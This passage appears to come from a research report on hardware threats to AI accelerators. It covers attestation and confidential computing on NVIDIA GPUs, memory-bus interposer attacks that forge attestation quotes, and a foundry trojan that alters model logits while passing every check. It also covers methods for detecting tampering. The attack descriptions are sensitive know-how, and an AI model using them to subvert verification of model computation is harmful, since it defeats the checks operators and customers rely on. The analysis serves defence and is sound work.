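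Policy work on AI supply chains has a different gap. Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, counts specialised hardware as part of that supply chain only if it is needed to develop a model. His definition excludes deployment, so it would leave out the chip that runs a finished model in a car.

### A time-shared rented GPU

When several customers rent the same GPU in turn, the most credible hardware attacker is another customer. Customers can run their own code on the card, and renting it for the few days an attack takes is cheap. GPUBreach showed that such an attacker might be able to steal another program's secret keys.

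The provider could do all of this more easily, since whoever controls the host can usually read the GPU's memory. But a provider caught spying on one customer could lose many others, and it would be an obvious suspect. A co-tenant using a false name and a stolen payment card risks much less.

This assessment applies to cards on which researchers have caused bit flips. They have not yet done so on any data-centre GPU with HBM. For a customer using those GPUs who is mainly worried about theft or corruption, the software is probably a greater concern than the hardware.

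### A dedicated data-centre server

A customer who rents or owns a whole server does not share it with other customers, so the most credible attacker is someone who can get malicious code into the server's software through a package, a model file or a stolen publishing key.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the routes most directly. For this study of the theft of AI companies' research methods, 20 experts judged which attacks each of RAND's levels of attacker could carry out. They considered several routes feasible even at OC1, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, and compromised software packages. They rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder for the less capable attackers.

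These ratings are opinions about stealing ideas, which can leak in a conversation. They are still consistent with past software attacks, including the second LiteLLM compromise, which began with an exposed key.

Someone who writes a malicious package could also try Rowhammer if the server has a vulnerable card, since the later attacks don't need a co-tenant.

The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed about many attacks, especially those involving side channels, physical access and supply chains, but generally agreed that people inside the organisation were a significant risk. An employee who can already log in to a server has little reason to tamper with its chips.

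### A camera or vehicle with a custom chip

For a camera or car with its own AI chip, the most credible hardware attacker is someone with physical access to the device. They can buy the same product and take it apart in their own laboratory for as long as they like. Once they understand it, they may need only a short time with the victim's device, perhaps in a repair shop or at night on the street. Someone who only wants a car to misread one sign can do so more cheaply by putting a sticker on the sign.

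The chip designer and the foundry are also more credible attackers here than in a data centre, because customers often send the design, and sometimes the model, to outside companies. The chip may run much the same model for years, so an attacker knows which model to target.

Warnecke and colleagues argue that nation-states and multinational corporations could carry out their attack, and that military and aerospace systems make it a realistic threat.

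But the attack also requires access to the finished device, and anyone with that access could try altering the model directly, without a trojan. The trojan is useful mainly when the owner checks the stored model for changes. A military user might do this, but the owner of a doorbell camera almost certainly would not. So for consumer devices, someone who tampers with the finished device is a more credible attacker than the chip's manufacturer. For a missile or a military drone, the manufacturer deserves at least as much attention.

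### Confirmed cases of hardware tampering

The best-documented case comes from files that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They describe how a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to organisations it wanted to spy on, installed hidden firmware, and sent the equipment on. The unit's tools included code in a computer's start-up firmware that survived reinstalling the operating system, and USB cables with hidden radio transmitters.

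These operations are strong evidence that a capable state will use the hardware supply chain and does not need a factory to do so, since the NSA changed the firmware of finished products or added parts to them. The files are not evidence that the NSA altered the circuits inside commercial chips, and the equipment was for networks rather than AI.

Another confirmed case involved fraud. In 2008, the FBI reported finding about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco network components in the United States, some of them in military and government systems. The sellers got unauthorised hardware past buyers who had good reasons to check, although counterfeit parts are not necessarily sabotaged and most counterfeiters want money.

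### Disputed claims about an FPGA and server boards

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in an FPGA sold for military use. They found an undocumented way to reach functions that were supposed to be locked, which could let someone read or change the chip's configuration. The manufacturer denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. Some news reports blamed China, while other people attributed the backdoor to an engineering or software flaw rather than sabotage.

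The dispute is mostly about intent, since the researchers did demonstrate a way into the chip. Amgain and colleagues list it among "documented silicon backdoors" to show that their own attack is practical. That description is fair if a backdoor means any hidden way into a chip, but the example gives much less support to their scenario of a malicious factory, because nobody has established that an outsider added anything to the design.

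The facts of the Supermicro case are disputed. In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny malicious chips on server motherboards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple, as well as government agencies. Supermicro, Amazon and Apple firmly denied this. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials.

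Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. People can photograph, X-ray and test a chip soldered to a motherboard, so if almost 30 companies had received such boards, at least one would probably have surfaced by now. The attack Bloomberg described is technically possible, but the report is not good evidence that it happened.

### China's questions about the H20

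The public allegation most relevant to AI accelerators concerns NVIDIA's H20, a data-centre chip that the company designed for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip, but presented no technical findings. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location, and American experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was ready.

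NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August, its chief security officer argued publicly against building in a "kill switch", a way to disable a chip remotely, because hackers could use it too.

A company's denial proves little by itself, but in this case there was hardly any evidence to rebut. The regulator's concern was partly about a feature that American politicians had openly proposed, rather than one that someone had found in an H20. China was also trying to reduce its dependence on American chips, and the United States was restricting NVIDIA's sales there, so both governments had reasons that had little to do with the chip's circuits for raising security concerns.

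The argument in 2026 was largely about trade, including the American licence to sell the more powerful H200 in China. The licence isn't evidence for or against a backdoor in the H20 or the H200. The inspection it requires on American soil could add to a Chinese buyer's worries, since the NSA has tampered with equipment in transit. Nobody is known to have published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

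No trojan has been confirmed in any deployed AI accelerator. Amgain and colleagues put this more weakly, acknowledging a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving such chips. Data attacks have a longer public record. Vassilev and colleagues list several cases of poisoning, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails.

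### Would a capable state choose hardware?

One argument against worrying about hardware trojans is that a state has easier options. Suppose an intelligence agency wants the weights of a private language model. It could trick an employee into giving up a password, buy a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about, or recruit someone inside the company. Any of these might work within months. To use a trojan, the agency would have to predict which chips the target would buy and get the trojan into one long before the purchase. It would still need a way to get terabytes of weights out of the building.

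The experts' ratings support this argument for weak attackers, but less so for strong ones. In RAND's 2024 study, experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. Eight of the 38 attack methods in that study were probably infeasible for anyone below OC4 but feasible above it. A state can also run several operations at once, such as using a stolen password now while preparing a tampered device for use in five years.

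People who consider hardware attacks a serious threat usually point to persistence, reach and deniability. A hardware trojan stays until someone replaces the chip, whereas a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, and a vendor can patch a software flaw. An altered design can reach every customer who buys the chip, including those whose computers never connect to the internet. Amgain and colleagues argue that a trojan's effects would look like a random hardware fault, so the victim would have to rule out an accident before accusing anyone.

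Each of these advantages has limits. A trojan that targets particular weights may stop working when the owner updates the model. Wide reach makes a trojan harder to deny, because each extra chip gives someone another chance to find the circuit. A trojan also stays in the chip as evidence after an attack, whereas software can delete itself. A manufacturer could more easily deny a design flaw that looks accidental than a circuit with no legitimate purpose.

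The NSA's interceptions, the best test of the argument, show that capable states don't always choose the easiest software route. The agency opened parcels even though it could break into computers remotely. But the interceptions also support part of the argument, because the NSA picked a fairly easy form of hardware attack, which it could aim at one customer and prepare after that customer had placed an order.

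The argument that attackers will choose an easier route therefore seems right for stealing weights from an ordinary company, where one successful break-in is enough. It is weakest for isolated systems, such as weapons, that stay in service for many years and that an attacker may want to disable at a particular moment. Between these two cases, an operator who expects a state to attack should probably worry about firmware and deliveries before circuitry.

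### What a lack of known cases shows

The absence of confirmed trojans is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have found and reported one. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that somebody has put a trojan into deployed AI accelerators. Let d be the probability that the public would know by now if they had. With no known case, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

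Suppose p is 10%. If d is 90%, the silence lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If d is only 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. These numbers are only examples, and nobody has a reliable estimate of p or d.

For a carefully designed trojan, d is probably low, because tests can easily miss one and operators normally replace a faulty accelerator without cutting it open to find out why it failed. Herpig cited a 2020 survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. That survey is old and was not about chips, but organisations without those tools are unlikely to be checking their chips for trojans.

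Victims may also keep quiet. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that counting detected attacks underestimates how often the most capable attackers succeed. Outsiders can't check the experts' claim, but it is consistent with the NSA's interceptions, which became widely known only through a leak.

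The size of the attack matters too. If each of n buyers has an independent chance q of finding the trojan and reporting it, then

d = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each buyer has a 0.1% chance of finding and disclosing a trojan, one sent to ten buyers has about a 1% chance of becoming public, and one sent to 5,000 buyers has more than a 99% chance. The second figure is too high because real buyers are not independent. Many run the same tests and would miss the same circuit. Even so, the lack of known cases is fairly good evidence against a crude trojan in a chip that thousands of companies use, but very little evidence against a few altered chips sent to one carefully chosen customer.

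However, weak detection does not make trojans more likely. The formula never gives a result above p, so someone who thinks trojans are common needs evidence for a high p, such as a state's known access to a factory or a suspicious circuit in a real chip.

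## What do attestation and confidential computing prove?

A customer who rents a GPU cannot open it to look for a trojan, but can ask for attestation, the device's signed statement about its identity and firmware. A valid statement is good evidence that a genuine GPU started with firmware the manufacturer recognises, but it is no evidence that the circuits match their design. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with a soldering iron and under $1,000 of equipment could pass a GPU's attestation checks while running a model with no protection.

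### From a fused key to a released secret

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which the device makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

Gu and colleagues traced how the H100 uses signatures. NVIDIA burns a different identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for that key, which a chain of certificates links to the company's root certificate. The fused key and the unchangeable start-up code form the root of trust, which every later check depends on and nothing else in the chip can check.

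Measured boot then records what the GPU loads. Code that is already running calculates the hash of each component before that component runs. Signature checks alone would accept any version that NVIDIA has signed, including an old one with a known flaw, but the hash shows which version it was. The H100 also uses the hashes to create the key that signs its reports:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware hashes)

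If someone changes the firmware, the GPU derives a different key.

Suppose a company stores its weights encrypted and wants to release the decryption key only to a GPU it trusts. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU for the company, sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records, most of them hashes of firmware or settings.
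3. The verifier follows the certificates back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA that none of the certificates has expired or lost its validity.
4. It checks the signature and the random number. A copy of yesterday's report would contain yesterday's number and fail.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the records.
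6. If everything matches, the company's key server sends the decryption key.

The verifier usually runs on the same rented machine as the GPU, so the company also needs evidence from the CPU that nobody has tampered with the verifier.

### A prompt's route through a confidential GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and administrators don't have. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU can also sign a report, called a quote, on the software that started inside the virtual machine. The inference engine runs there, and the customer's encrypted connection has to end there because the engine needs to read the prompt.

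The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts the prompt and puts it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. Each message uses a counter, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker sends again.

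A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of the protected region and most control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading every register address on an H100 from outside. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA doesn't publish what they do.

Some of the traffic remains unencrypted. Messages between the driver and the GPU System Processor have plaintext headers that contain pointers to the next message. A malicious host can't alter the commands, but it could change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected, and the time a transfer takes reveals something about its size.

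Gu and colleagues could not inspect the path that carries prompts and weights, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed. They inferred that the path must encrypt the data. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some support for this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. When they copied 8.25 gigabytes out of a B200, a newer data-centre GPU, they recorded 8.44 gigabytes passing through the decryption software.

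Inside the H100's sealed package, the weights and prompts are unencrypted in memory. The design assumes that attackers can't probe the package without destroying it. Links between H100s are also unencrypted, but NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes Blackwell as also encrypting GPU memory, but its researchers had no Blackwell GPU to test.

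### How much slower is a confidential model?

Measured performance losses from confidential mode range from almost none to about 40%, depending mainly on the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single H100 on Google Cloud. They work at Anonym, part of Mozilla, and have no obvious stake in the result. In confidential mode, Mistral-7B's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell from 994 to 820.

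These are losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the figure for confidential mode. Its percentages are the extra capacity an operator would need to make up for the loss, so they are useful for planning but overstate the drop in speed.

In confidential mode, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral, from 280 to 341 seconds, and by 27.8% for Qwen3, but the server was badly overloaded. It received ten Mistral requests a second and completed at most about 1.5 a second in the team's other test, so most of the Mistral wait must have been time in the queue. When the team instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the typical time per request rose by 12.3% to 15.6% for Mistral and by about 9% for Qwen3, apart from one outlier. Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of start-up software, was off throughout.

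Asad and Grunseid report losses of only 1% to 3% on well-configured B200s. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but their explanation of the cost is the most detailed available. They found that most of it on a single GPU comes from submitting work rather than from encrypting data. Submitting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, so

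extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

In a test of vLLM with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, each step needed about 185 submissions, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and reduced output by a third. An operator can avoid much of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernels so that the CPU can submit them all at once. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step reduced the extra time from 141% to 4%.

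| Work on B200 GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified SGLang (another inference engine) | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, patched SGLang, a different model | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight GPUs, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3%, rising to 5.4% under heavy load |
| Eight GPUs, replies of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10% to 13% |

The eight-GPU inference figures come from a large mixture-of-experts model. They are higher for short replies because processing the prompt sends a lot of encrypted traffic between GPUs.

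*Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the newer H200, where overhead is high for short prompts and small batches but falls as both grow. An operator running standard software without tuning should probably plan for a loss closer to the Google Cloud results than to 3%, or even worse.

### What a valid report establishes

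| Claim | Does a valid GPU report support it? |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA made this GPU | Yes, unless the GPU's key has leaked |
| It started with firmware on NVIDIA's list | Yes |
| Confidential mode is on | Yes |
| The firmware has no security flaws | No, only that NVIDIA recognises the version |
| The GPU is in the machine that the customer is using | Not by itself |
| The circuits match NVIDIA's design | No |
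| NVIDIA is honest | No, since NVIDIA issues both the certificates and the reference values |
| The weights are harmless | No |

The last row needs some qualification. A company's virtual machine could include a program that checks the weights' hash against a known one, and the CPU's quote would show that this program was there. This establishes which model the machine loaded, but not whether someone had poisoned its training data.

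Measured boot also records only what the GPU loaded at startup, so a bit that flips in the weights later doesn't change the records.

Encrypted memory keeps the cloud provider from reading a chatbot user's prompts, but the company that runs the chatbot writes the software inside the virtual machine, and that software could save every prompt. The CPU's quote helps only if the user, or someone the user trusts, knows what the measured software does. The company could publish its source code and let outsiders rebuild it and compare the hashes.

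Attestation is most useful against someone who tampers with firmware after the GPU leaves the factory. If an agency intercepted a shipment and replaced measured GPU firmware, as the NSA did with network equipment, the new firmware would fail the signature check or produce a different hash. But the attestation report covers only the GPU, so it would not show an implant in the server's network card.

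### A trojan that passes every check

Suppose that an employee of a foundry adds a circuit to a GPU that raises one logit whenever a rare pattern appears. NVIDIA doesn't know about the circuit, so it gives the chip an identity key and a certificate like any other. The start-up code is the same as in a clean chip, and so is the firmware. The GPU's report can be written as

report = sign(random number, h(c₁), …, h(c₆₄))

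where c₁ to c₆₄ are the measured components and settings, and h is the hash function. In the earlier formula, y = F(x, w_H, H), the added circuit is part of H. Since it is not among the measured components, all 64 records match the reference values. The company's key server releases the decryption key, and the altered chip decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Encryption doesn't protect data from a trojan in the chip, because the chip has to decrypt the data before it can compute on it. A more sophisticated trojan could interfere with the attestation measurements and return the expected hash for firmware that someone had replaced.

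Confidential mode even makes some kinds of inspection harder. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables NVIDIA's tools for profiling kernels and restricts precise timing, because both could leak protected data. A customer looking for unusual behaviour in the chip would therefore have to rely more on testing the model's answers or recomputing them elsewhere.

A dishonest vendor could sign malicious firmware and add the firmware's hash to the list of reference values. Every customer's attestation check would then pass, so the vendor wouldn't need a trojan.

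### Three attacks on the memory bus

The CPU side turned out to be easier to attack than the GPU side. In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The CPU encrypts data before sending it to the module, but the interposer gives the attacker access to the encrypted traffic.

All three exploit deterministic encryption. On the affected servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. The researchers used this to steal signing keys. Suppose a signing program processes a secret number two bits at a time, using each pair to select one of four table entries. An attacker who has recorded each entry's ciphertext can see which one the program used and so learn those two bits. Repeating this for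 every pair reveals the whole number, from which the attacker can calculate the key.

WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read encrypted traffic on servers with DDR4 memory. It broke SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek, the interposer was built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes.

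Battering RAM changes the traffic as well as reading it. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to the announcement from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Intel and AMD had already added start-up checks against an earlier attack of this kind. The new interposer passes these checks because it behaves normally during start-up, and the attacker switches it on later (The Hacker News, 2025). It then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls.

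In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, a device that records digital signals. They also had to modify the server's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could watch.

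| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | A memory slot and the server's software | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | A memory slot and the operating system's kernel | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

### What TEE.fail means for GPU attestation

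Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel uses to vouch for a server. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust rating. The key let them sign false attestation quotes on any CPU. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they produced a quote with meaningless measurements that still passed at that rating.

They then got past NVIDIA's check, without stealing anything from a GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own. This worked because NVIDIA's report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). Normally, the CPU's quote would show that an honest verifier had checked the GPU attached to that machine, but the researchers could forge the quote. They ran two applications this way,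 including a front end for a language model, with no protection for the data.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as defeating the latest protections from all three chipmakers. For NVIDIA, this is true of the service a customer would use but not of the GPU itself, because the attack did not extract the GPU's identity key or read its memory.

The attacker also doesn't need access to the victim's data centre. A dishonest company could buy one Intel server, extract its key in private, and offer "confidential" GPUs on which it can spy on customers' work. The server would cost far more than the interposer, and the attack takes skill, but both are well within reach of a small criminal group.

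### Who is the protection supposed to keep out?

Intel and AMD don't treat these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel states that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and says it published this limit in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. Its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, but keeps physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

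Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that can help detect redirected memory, as in Battering RAM. It shouldn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks read memory traffic without changing it.

The usual objection is that customers buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the data-centre operator, who has physical access to every server. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the Battering RAM attack. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain services, which often let anyone join with a server at home. Many of these services chose confidential computing so that users would not have to trust the server's owner.

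Specialists describe the limits of confidential computing differently. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may have physical access to the host and its memory, and rule out only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. Asad and Grunseid say that the technology keeps out someone with physical access and that the hardware detects replayed memory. Intel's statement contradicts them on replay by a physical attacker. Ordinary customers can hardly be expected to know the limits if people who study these systems get them wrong, and Goodin reports that vendors don't make the exclusion of physical attacks prominent.

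The vendors' position is consistent with what they published, but "protection from the cloud provider" is a misleading description of the product, because a provider determined to read a customer's data can still send someone to physically attack the server. If the CPU and GPU have no exploitable flaws, the product does protect against an intruder who takes over the host remotely, or an administrator who can log in but can't touch the server. That is worth having, because far more people can usually log in to a server than can open it.

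### Relay attacks and possible fixes

In 2026, researchers described relay attacks on the attestation exchange, a different weakness. The random number in the first step prevents someone from reusing an old report, but a malicious server can forward the number to a genuine machine and return that machine's answer. The customer verifies the genuine machine and then sends data to the malicious one. SC Media UK reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

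Attackers can also exploit software flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues cite 12 papers on security flaws in the two technologies, including a 2026 attack, TELESCOPE, that uses a neighbouring processor core's performance counters to leak encrypted data from TDX. Vendors can fix many of these flaws by updating firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a CPU.

Intel has said that no microcode update can change the deterministic encryption engine in its current CPUs, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Older SGX chips for personal computers used a stronger method, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped it to support as much as a terabyte.

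The link between CPU and GPU may improve sooner. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added early support for authenticating devices and encrypting the PCIe link in hardware. With further support, the GPU could access the virtual machine's memory without the staging buffer. That would leave less data exposed, but it wouldn't help a customer who had accepted a forged quote, because the attacker would control the software that reports on the link.

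For now, the most practical defence against a stolen attestation key is to check where the server is. Some blockchain services have started to require proof that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only CPUs from an approved list. Intel suggests that platform owners use the certificates from attestation to show which machines they control. These checks could exclude a server in an attacker's home, but they rely on the cloud company to guard its machines.

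## Can testing reveal tampered hardware?

Testing can reveal a crude hardware trojan, and sometimes a subtle one, but it cannot show that a chip is clean. Attestation doesn't cover a chip's circuits, so anyone who suspects tampering there has to test the chip, open it, or check its outputs. Several of these methods require information that only the chipmaker has. An operator without that information can still recompute a service's outputs on other hardware, but this catches a trojan with a rare trigger only if the triggering input is among those recomputed.

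### How many tests would find a trigger?

Functional testing means running inputs through a chip and comparing the outputs with answers known to be correct. Suppose a trojan fires when k bits match a stored pattern, and a random test matches it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that N tests set it off at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ

Ten million tests have only about a 0.23% chance of finding a 32-bit trigger. A 95% chance takes about 12.9 billion tests. A chip that handles 10,000 inputs a second would finish those in 15 days, so a patient tester could find this trigger. But every extra bit doubles the number of tests needed. The same search for a 48-bit trigger, which needs only slightly more circuitry, would take about 2,700 years.

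An accuracy benchmark is a much weaker test. If it has 10,000 inputs, the chance that any of them sets off the 32-bit trigger is about 0.0002%, and repeating the benchmark doesn't help because the inputs are the same. Even if one input activated the trojan, the score would change by only 0.01 percentage points. A normal score therefore shows that the chip handles ordinary inputs correctly, which a chip with a well-designed trojan would also do.

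The formula doesn't apply to trojans that count inferences, which may never fire in a short test, or to those that only leak data.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Inspectors can also open a chip and compare its circuits with the layout file. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using real chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres to the newer 28-nanometre process, which has smaller parts. One team created ten differences between each chip and its layout by editing the layout file rather than making altered chips. The results table lists four extra logic cells and six cells swapped for another type, but another of the team's slides reverses these numbers.

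The other team removed silicon from the back of each chip until the cells were visible, photographed them with an electron microscope, and aligned the images with the layout. Their software checked for extra cells by looking for metal connections where there should be only filler, and for swapped cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the same type.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
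|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. A person could check that many alarms by eye, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. All three missed changes were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. A real trojan would usually change more than one cell, which makes it easier to find. If inspectors missed each swapped cell half the time, they would miss all ten cells in a ten-cell trojan only about once in a thousand inspections.

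Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to large chips if the images are good enough. That is plausible, but a data-centre GPU would be much harder to image. The 28 nm images covered less than one square millimetre, whereas a large GPU die measures around 800 square millimetres. At the same pace, one microscope would need more than three years to image it, and its parts would be much smaller than those on the 28 nm chip.

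Inspection also destroys the chip, so buyers can inspect only a sample. If a factory altered one chip in every hundred, a sample of 20 would include an altered one only about 18% of the time. The images show the layer that contains the cells, but not the wiring above it.

Designers can try to prevent tampering by leaving no room in a chip's layout for a foundry to add a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

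### What if the designer is the suspect?

Testers compare a suspect chip against a golden reference, which is a chip or design known to be clean. In the imaging study, the reference was the original layout file, because the researchers assumed that an attacker could tamper with the chip only at the factory or in transit. If the designer or a supplier of circuit blocks had planted the trojan, the layout would contain it too, and the chip would match.

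Warnecke and colleagues point out that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, has the same problem, since the suspect would have to carry it out. They see no option but to reverse engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions, which is difficult. Most operators who buy a GPU also don't have its layout.

Power and timing fingerprints also need a golden reference. A fingerprint records how much power a chip draws, or how long its signals take, during a fixed set of operations. A trojan's trigger circuit uses a little power even while waiting, and it can slow the signals it monitors. But clean chips differ from each other too, so testers need to know how unusual a measurement is:

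z = (p − μ) / σ

Here p is the suspect chip's power use, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for clean chips. Suppose σ is 2% of μ. The largest power increase estimated for HAMLOCK, 3.39%, gives a z of about 1.7, which about one clean chip in 22 would exceed. An increase of 0.05% gives a z of 0.025, far too small to notice on a single chip. Amgain and colleagues, who did not test their trojan this way, say that effective power or timing analysis often needs special sensors on the chip, which are hard to design. A dishonest foundry would also make those sensors.

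Timing a whole inference is even less useful. Chips pass results along at regular clock ticks, so a small delay doesn't change the total time if the result is still ready by the next tick. The trojan in *Evil from Within* added no clock cycles. A tester would have to measure the delay along individual paths inside the chip.

Testers can get a golden reference by fingerprinting several chips, then opening them to check that they match the layout. They then compare the fingerprints of the remaining chips with the reference. This can work against a foundry that altered only some of the chips. It requires a trustworthy layout, so it doesn't help against a dishonest designer.

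### Recomputing answers on another company's chip

Recomputation means running the same input through the same model on a second system and comparing the outputs. The second chip doesn't have to be completely clean, as long as it doesn't have the same trojan. Another GPU of the same type isn't enough if someone altered the shared design, because both would give the same wrong answer. A chip from an independent vendor is better, although the two vendors may use the same foundry or license the same circuit blocks.

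However, untampered chips often round differently because they add numbers in different orders, as the A100 and H100 did in an earlier example. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

GPUs split long sums among many circuits. The order in which they add the numbers affects rounding, and it depends on the chip, the software and often the number of requests processed together. These small rounding differences can change which token comes next, after which the rest of the reply may diverge. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, always choosing its most likely token, gave 80 different replies to 1,000 copies of the same prompt.

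*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured such differences in models that turn text into lists of numbers. With 32-bit arithmetic, results from the two main processor families, x86 and ARM, differed by at most 0.00000019. With 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, changing the batch size caused differences of about 0.0001. One 8-bit method changed results by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. The size at which a difference becomes suspicious therefore depends on the number format.

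### How verifiers set a tolerance

A verifier first needs to know how much the outputs of untampered systems differ. They run the model on several acceptable set-ups, measure the differences, and set a limit slightly above them.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a service's computation using activations from just before the model computes its logits. Every 32 tokens, the service records the 128 largest activations in a compact form. The verifier recomputes them and counts how many have a different floating-point exponent. When honest set-ups differed in GPU type, number of GPUs or attention software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly changed the prompt, and at least 125 when they swapped the model. They set the limit at 38 differing exponents and used further limits for the precision bits.

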